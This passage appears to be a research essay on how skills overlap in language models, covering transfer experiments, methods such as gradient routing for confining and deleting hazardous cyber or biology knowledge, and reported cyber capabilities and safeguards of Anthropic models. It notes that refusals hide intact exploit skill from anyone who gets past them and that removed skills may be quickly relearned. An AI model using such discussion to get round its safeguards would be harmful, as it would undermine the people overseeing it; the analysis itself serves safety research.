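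Agents can also be better at patching vulnerabilities than at finding them. The *BountyBench* agents completed patching tasks worth $69,508 in real rewards, but finding tasks worth only $9,700. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests both by having agents audit and repair programs without telling them what is wrong. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67 per cent of first attempts, and the ranking of agents changed with the programming language and the type of weakness. "Patching" may therefore be several skills that overlap with exploiting to different degrees, and a developer who protected only one of them could damage the rest.

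Removing a model's ability to exploit security flaws might also make it worse at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two as distinct skills and finds that Mythos Preview made a clear jump in exploiting flaws, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend across about fifteen benchmarks. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker, since the companies that found more with the model were also spending much more on the search. But Epoch AI thinks the model raises few false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Two companies also reported that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which ones to fix.

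If so, exploiting is part of careful finding, and a developer could not remove it without weakening defenders somewhat, whichever subskills they chose to target. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes a similar position and describes measuring AI's offensive capabilities as an essential first step towards better defences. The argument is strongest for checking and ranking flaws, and weaker for patching an already confirmed flaw, where an exploit adds less.

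### Having a skill and being willing to use it

A model that refuses to write exploits can get the same score as one that can't write them. If a model could succeed at 60 per cent of exploit tasks but attempts only 5 per cent of them, its score is 3 per cent. Its subskills are all intact, and it will succeed 60 per cent of the time for anyone who gets past the refusals.

Anthropic tried to change both ability and access in Claude Opus 4.7. According to ITPro, the company said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests. If the training worked by weakening subskills, the overlap calculations apply, and the model may also have become worse at patching. Blocking requests doesn't change the subskills, so it can't harm patching through overlap. It can still hinder a defender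 if a request to test a patch is wrongly classified as an attack.

Differences in models' willingness to do a task can also distort correlations between benchmarks. If some developers train their models to refuse exploit tasks and others don't, exploit scores will vary for reasons unrelated to patching. This will probably lower the correlation between exploit and patching scores, even if the two skills share most of their subskills.

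Retraining can help distinguish a hidden skill from a missing one. After deleting neurons from their small networks, Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for 1,000 more steps on the composite task alone. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so when performance returned, they concluded that some of the mechanism had survived. Overlap makes this test harder to interpret in a language model. In the hypothetical case, a model that has lost the 30 subskills used only for exploiting flaws still has the other 70. It would relearn to exploit flaws faster than a model that started with none of the 100, even though it had lost part of the skill.

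## Experiments on training and removing single skills

Psychologists have tested for more than a century whether training people in one skill improves another. Developers of language models can try both training a skill and removing one, starting each time from an identical copy of the model.

### Practice in people

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, asked whether practice at one task strengthens a general power such as attention or observation. In one experiment, people practised marking every word containing both *e* and *s* on a printed page until they were considerably faster. Before and after this practice, they took tests on related tasks, such as marking words with other letters or words with spelling mistakes.

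In another experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better with practice, but all except one improved less on other shapes than on shapes like the ones they had practised. Some made no progress on the test shapes. Skill was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but 3.1 for areas of 42. With about ten guesses per area, that difference could be luck, but in four of six such series the jumps in error were too large or too frequent to be chance.

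Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks have identical elements, and they suggested some possible elements. A person who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it. Someone who notices that their guesses tend to be too low can correct for this with any shape. Fifteen years before Thomson's paper, they also argued that a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that improving one improves the other, because people may have been born with more of both. But they took the absence of a correlation as evidence against transfer.

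According to Kovacs and Conway, later training studies rarely found gains on tasks very different from the trained ones either. The people in Jensen's example who learned to repeat 70 digits could still repeat only about seven letters. These results are hard to explain with the bonds model. In Thomson's example with four tests, the narrowest test uses 36 bonds, and the other three tests together probably use all but one of them. If practice raised the score on only the narrowest test, the whole gain would have to come from that one bond.

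Spearman's theory can more easily explain a gain from practice on the narrow test, because it attributes two-thirds of the variance to a specific factor that practice could improve. But the richest of the four tests has a loading of 0.91 on *g*. If practice greatly raised a score on that test, either *g* rose, and the other scores should have risen too, or a specific factor that normally matters little came to matter a lot. Defenders of either theory can reply, as with digit span, that practice creates something new, but neither theory predicts when that will happen.

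### Mathematics training by two methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, then tested them on other subjects. Qwen3-14B-Base is a text predictor with 14 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Two copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. A larger model wrote the example solutions, and Huan and colleagues kept only those that reached the right answer. One copy learned from solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, with long reasoning, and the other from solutions written in its ordinary mode. A third copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted the problems itself and became more likely to repeat whatever had led to correct answers.

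The table shows the scores in per cent, rounded to whole numbers. The mathematics row is the average of four tests.

| Test | Before training | Copying long solutions | Copying ordinary solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 32 | 54 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43 | 56 | 49 | 58 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30 | 22 | 24 | 41 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 11 | 69 | 69 | 65 |
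| HeadQA (medicine) | 38 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10 | 2 | 5 | 28 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 68 | 38 | 66 | 74 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69 | 42 | 41 | 70 |
| HaluEval (spotting false information) | 36 | 2 | 3 | 41 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on all eight other tests. Copying solutions, whether long or ordinary, improved it on two and made it worse on six.

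Overlap alone can't explain these results, because all three copies of the model started with the same subskills shared between mathematics and programming. Copying long solutions raised the mathematics average by 22 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by a similar amount, 26 points. But the programming score fell by 8 points with copying and rose by 11 with reinforcement learning. The two methods may have improved different subskills, which Thomson's model allows. It doesn't allow the fall, so something in the copying must have interfered with what the language model could already do.

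The interference also occurred within mathematics. Training the model to copy long solutions raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, from 13 to 52 per cent, but lowered its score on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, from 28 to 25. Reinforcement learning raised both scores. Judged on AIME alone, the two methods would have seemed to teach mathematics about equally well.

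### How much of the change is transfer?

Huan and colleagues summarise their results with a "Transferability Index", which is the average percentage gain over the starting score in a group of tests, divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The published index for the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine) is 79.6 per cent for reinforcement learning, 68.6 per cent for copying long solutions and 741.5 per cent for copying ordinary ones.

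Taken literally, the last figure means that training on ordinary solutions helped other kinds of reasoning more than seven times as much as it helped mathematics. The figure is this high almost entirely because of the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 per cent, a relative gain of 548 per cent. The average relative gain in mathematics was 18 per cent.

The planning test also hides the difference between reinforcement learning and copying long solutions. Applying the formula to the published scores gives 84 per cent for reinforcement learning and 86 per cent for copying long solutions. These results don't match the published figures, and they make the two methods look equally good. Without the planning test, the same calculation gives 15 per cent for reinforcement learning, about zero for copying long solutions and −25 per cent for copying ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning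 still does best, but the transfer is much smaller than the index suggests.

Mathematics training probably did not teach the model to plan. Three training runs with very different effects on mathematics all brought the planning score to between 65 and 69 per cent. The run that improved mathematics by less than 5 points improved planning by 59. Under Thomson's model, if training strengthens all the subskills of mathematics evenly, no other skill can gain more than mathematics does, measured as a percentage of the maximum score. A larger gain is possible only if the training concentrates on subskills that make up a small part of mathematics and a large part of the other test. Giving answers in the form the test requires would fit this description. The original model may have been able to solve many of the planning problems but lost marks for how it presented the answers.

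Some of the losses may have the same cause. After copying solutions, the model scored 2 or 3 per cent on HaluEval, which tests whether it can recognise false information. Guessing at yes-or-no questions should give a score of about half, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Huan and colleagues call such losses forgetting, but a model could get the same scores if it kept the ability and answered everything like a mathematics problem. Drożdż and Heilbron's method of comparing the probabilities that a model gives to right and wrong answers could help to show whether the ability was lost.

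The science and programming scores are better evidence. Science improved by 6 to 15 points under all three methods, as expected if mathematics and science questions share calculation and step-by-step argument. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so part of that gain could again come from the form of the answer. Programming improved only with reinforcement learning, by 11 points. This is probably the clearest sign of transfer in the experiment, because a change of format alone is less likely to produce a working program.

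Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. They gave each model the same questions both times, reduced its activity to two numbers per layer by principal component analysis, and measured how far the average moved. On mathematics questions, the average moved 8.5 units with reinforcement learning, 19.2 with long solutions and 21.4 with ordinary ones. They argue that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less.

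That explanation doesn't account for the largest losses. On the four tests that need little reasoning, internal activity shifted almost as much with reinforcement learning (36.9) as with copying long solutions (38.2). But the average score on those tests was 53 per cent with reinforcement learning and 21 per cent with copying, so the size of a change inside a model is evidently a poor predictor of the harm it does.

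Their comparison of word choices is more suggestive. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", while copying changed many kinds of words, some of them irrelevant to the task. A habit of stopping to reconsider could help with programming as well as mathematics. If so, it would be a widely shared subskill, similar to the executive processes of Kovacs and Conway. Testing this would require changing only that habit and measuring which scores changed.

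The same pattern appeared in a survey of more than 20 published reasoning models. Those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their mathematical gains more consistently, and those trained by copying often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The surveyed models also differ in size, design and data, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence, even with only one model per column. But it doesn't separate the training method from the source of the text, because the copying models learned from another model's text and the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. Training a fourth copy to reproduce its own correct solutions would show which matters more.

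### Combining skills learned separately

Transfer can also mean that two skills learned separately work together on a task that needs both. *Skill-Mix* and its successors tested this with written texts. *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning* (2024) tested it with simple grid worlds in which a language model chooses the moves. The tasks draw on three core skills: going to a given place, opening a door and picking up a box. The model was trained on two kinds of grid, A and B, and a third kind, C, required the skills from both.

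A model trained only on B succeeded on 81 per cent of new B grids but could not solve C grids. A model trained on A and B succeeded on 60 per cent of C grids, although it had never practised the combination. It could not have done this just by memorising routes for individual tasks.

The failure of the first model fits a theory in which every subskill is necessary. Suppose B requires going to a place and one of the other two skills. The model trained on B then has two of the three subskills that C requires. If subskills added up, it should be about two-thirds as good at C as a model with all three. But a model that can't open a door can't get any further, even if it's good at reaching the door. The scoring also contributes, because it gives no partial credit for reaching the door.

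Combining skills also seems to add little difficulty of its own. If a model completed each half of a C task 81 per cent of the time, independently of the other half, it would complete both 66 per cent of the time (0.81²), which is close to the 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 81 per cent comes from a model trained on B alone.

Models did much worse on the digit operations in *When Skills Fail to Compose* when they had to apply two in a single step. The difference from the grid results may lie in the tasks. In a grid, the model opens the door and then sees where it is, so the intermediate result is stored in the environment. Models also did well on the digit operations once they could write down the first result before starting the second operation. Skills that combine in sequence may therefore fail to combine inside a single step, and an experiment on one kind of combination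 gives little evidence about the other.

Learning a skill can also depend on training in its prerequisites. Michaud and colleagues' small networks, for example, learned a composite task only when the training data included its simpler parts. The grid experiment is weaker evidence of this because the language model had already learned from ordinary text what doors and boxes are. It learned from A and B how that knowledge applied to the grids, so it wasn't learning the skills from scratch.

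### Confining a skill to chosen parameters

A developer who wants a model without a certain skill can filter out the texts that teach it, but then the model won't learn whatever else those texts would have taught. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on those texts, control which part of the model stores what it learns from them, and delete that part later.

In ordinary training, a computer gives the model a text, measures the error in its predictions, and calculates the small change to each parameter that would reduce the error. These changes are called the gradient. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, blocks some of these changes depending on the text. It may then let texts on the dangerous subject change mainly a reserved set of parameters and let other texts change mainly the rest.

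*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares several ways to remove a subject, in this case biology, from a language model. Each method has a trade-off between forgetting that subject and retaining everything else. The paper measures retention separately for general knowledge and for subjects close to biology. This separation is useful for studying overlap, because removing a subject should do the most harm to the subjects that share the most subskills with it.

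The original form of gradient routing blocks the error signal as it travels back through the model's internal activity. A variant called activation masking switches off the general parameters while the model processes target texts. Neither prevents target texts from changing one set of layers, so some of what the model learns from them can leak into the parameters the developer means to keep. Both gave roughly the same trade-off as a lenient data filter but needed more computation, especially gradient routing. By the end of training, gradient routing's errors on target texts and on other texts were about as large as those of the filtered model a fifth of the way through. Selective gradient masking, which *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes, achieved a better trade-off than either.

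*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, aiming to move that knowledge into a removable part of the model. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates only the few that score highest.

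The developer reserves some experts for the hazardous subject, then trains the model as follows:

- On hazardous text, only the reserved experts and the router change. The original experts can still take part in the calculation.
- On general text, the router can't choose the reserved experts, because the method sets their scores to minus infinity. Only the original experts and the router change.
- Everything else stays fixed throughout, including the attention layers and the experts that every token uses.

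New hazardous knowledge can therefore be stored only in the reserved experts, apart from whatever the router learns. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* argues that the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts will decay, because general text no longer reinforces it.

An overlap account suggests that the decay will be selective. Subskills that general skills also use should survive in the original experts, because general text supports them. Only the subskills exclusive to the hazardous skill should fade. Anything stored in the attention layers can't fade, because training doesn't change those layers. Variable tracking is a likely example, since Tang and colleagues traced parts of it to attention heads.

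### Does confinement reveal overlap or change it?

If a developer deletes the reserved parameters and other skills remain intact, the removed skill may still have had subskills in common with them, because the training may have made the model learn those subskills separately for each skill. Suppose two skills use 300 subskills each and have 90 in common, so that an ordinary model needs 510 different subskills for both. A model that isn't allowed to share could learn the 90 twice, once in each set of parameters, for a total of 600. The developer could then delete all 300 subskills of one skill without affecting the other. The proportion of each skill's subskills used only by that skill would have risen from 70 to 100 per cent, although the two tasks still require the same operations.

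The mixture-of-experts method doesn't force this kind of duplication, because the model can still use its original experts on hazardous text. The reserved experts may therefore learn only what the rest of the model lacks. Deleting them would then leave the shared subskills in place, and the hazardous skill could be easy to relearn, as in the earlier hypothetical case of exploiting software flaws.

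These two outcomes look the same on a test given right after the deletion, since in both cases the model fails at the hazardous skill and does well at the others. A developer could distinguish them by training both this model and one that never saw the hazardous texts on the hazardous skill, then counting how many examples each needs to reach the same score. However, the model that never saw the texts will still have learned the shared subskills from other sources, so a small difference in relearning speed would not show that the two skills have nothing in common.

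The overhead of confinement could in principle measure overlap, because learning shared subskills twice takes extra parameters and training. But the overhead also depends heavily on the method. Gradient routing confined the same kind of knowledge as selective gradient masking at a worse trade-off, so much of its overhead must come from the way it blocks updates. To measure overlap this way, a researcher would have to apply one method to several subjects of equal difficulty and see which took the most overhead to separate from the rest.

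Deleting parts of an ordinarily trained model is a more direct way to find existing overlap, because nothing has pushed the skills apart. Michaud and colleagues found that small networks that learned the same tasks could differ in how separable those tasks were, depending on the networks' random starting values. If this is also true of large models, two skills have no fixed amount of parameter overlap for an experiment to reveal, and a developer has some freedom to choose how much they overlap.

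### The cyber skill of Anthropic's models

Anthropic published several statements in 2026 about how its models acquired, or failed to acquire, the skill of attacking software. None describes a controlled experiment, but they are relevant to whether general training produces this skill and whether a developer can suppress it.

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's cyber skill to general improvements, not explicit training. In April, they also reported a broader test in which they gave their models about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

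Minor crashes a little more than doubled, while cases of complete control rose from zero to ten. General improvement alone could produce a jump like this if a complete attack needs many subskills to work at once. The next table illustrates the effect with invented numbers, assuming that every subskill is equally reliable and that a task succeeds only if all its subskills do.

| Reliability of each subskill | Task that needs 2 subskills | Task that needs 20 subskills |
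|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 0.08% |
| 85% | 72% | 4% |
| 90% | 81% | 12% |

If general training raises the reliability of each subskill from 70 to 90 per cent, the success rate on the simple task less than doubles, while the rate on the complex one rises about 150-fold. An observer would see a new skill appear even though no training had aimed at it.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, suggests a simpler explanation, that the skill came from explicit and serious reinforcement learning. The improvement would then be the result of practice and wouldn't be evidence of transfer. The post presents this as a suspicion, and Anthropic is in a better position to know how it trained the model. Still, "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that training on general programming problems may have included finding bugs or making programs fail, which would be practice at part of the skill.

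The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. The institute reports that the model couldn't complete one centred on industrial control systems, but that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show a weakness with such systems. The model's results also kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. The final score on a long task therefore doesn't show whether a model failed because one subskill was weak or because it had too few tokens.

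A week after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the model whose cyber skill it had tried to reduce selectively. The release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, does not name the method or give a measurement of its effect, but it describes the model as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi summarised the model's cyber skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6.

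Opus 4.7's better programming and unchanged cyber skill are consistent with a successful selective reduction. But if the two skills share many subskills, removing some of them should also have made programming improve less than it otherwise would have, and the published results don't show whether this happened. The efforts to reduce cyber skill may also have had no effect, with cyber skill staying level anyway. Only a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without these efforts could distinguish between these possibilities.

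Anthropic instead chose not to train the next two models in the series on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, released in May, describes the model as somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when its safeguards are off. With them on, the two performed about the same. The improvement was small, but it was in the direction we would expect if general training transfers to cyber tasks.

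The results for Opus 5, which followed in July, are more striking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model improved substantially on cyber tasks without being trained on them. It came close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model, at finding flaws, but stayed far behind at exploiting them. Its general programming had clearly improved as well, since it more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on one software engineering benchmark.

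This fits an overlap account in which finding flaws uses mostly the subskills of ordinary programming, while exploiting them also requires some that ordinary programming rarely trains. Programmers look for mistakes in code every day but have little reason to turn them into attacks. If the extra subskills are essential, leaving out cyber training would reduce a model's ability to exploit flaws much more than its ability to find them.

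There are at least two other explanations. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, agrees that the missing training contributed but suspects that model size is also key, because a larger model may gain more on the hardest tasks than on everyday ones. The invented table shows how this could work. Two models whose subskills are 85 and 90 per cent reliable would be fairly close on the simple task, at 72 and 81 per cent, but on the complex one the better model would succeed about three times as often, at 12 per cent compared with 4. Exploiting would therefore lag behind finding even if it used no special subskills.

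The other possibility is that Opus 5 learned about attacks directly from its training text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls general gains only the likely cause of any cyber skill. It also says the training data includes public internet text, and people discuss security flaws at length online. Avoiding cyber tasks in later training doesn't remove that text. Some of the improvement may therefore be direct learning from a larger or better collection of text rather than transfer from programming.

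The gap between the models would be better evidence if Anthropic had described Mythos 5's training as plainly as Opus 5's. It reports that Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 also had no cyber training, a lack of that training can't explain why Opus 5 falls behind, and size or general ability becomes the more likely cause. If Mythos 5 did have cyber training, the comparison supports the idea that exploiting has subskills of its own.

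Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone to keep the two skills apart. The safeguards on Opus 5 allow it to look for flaws in source code but block requests to write exploits, whether or not the underlying skills overlap. Safeguards also affect what a benchmark measures. When the safeguards on Fable 5, another Anthropic model, detect a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Fable 5's cyber scores are therefore close to those of Opus 4.8 and reveal little about Fable 5's own subskills.
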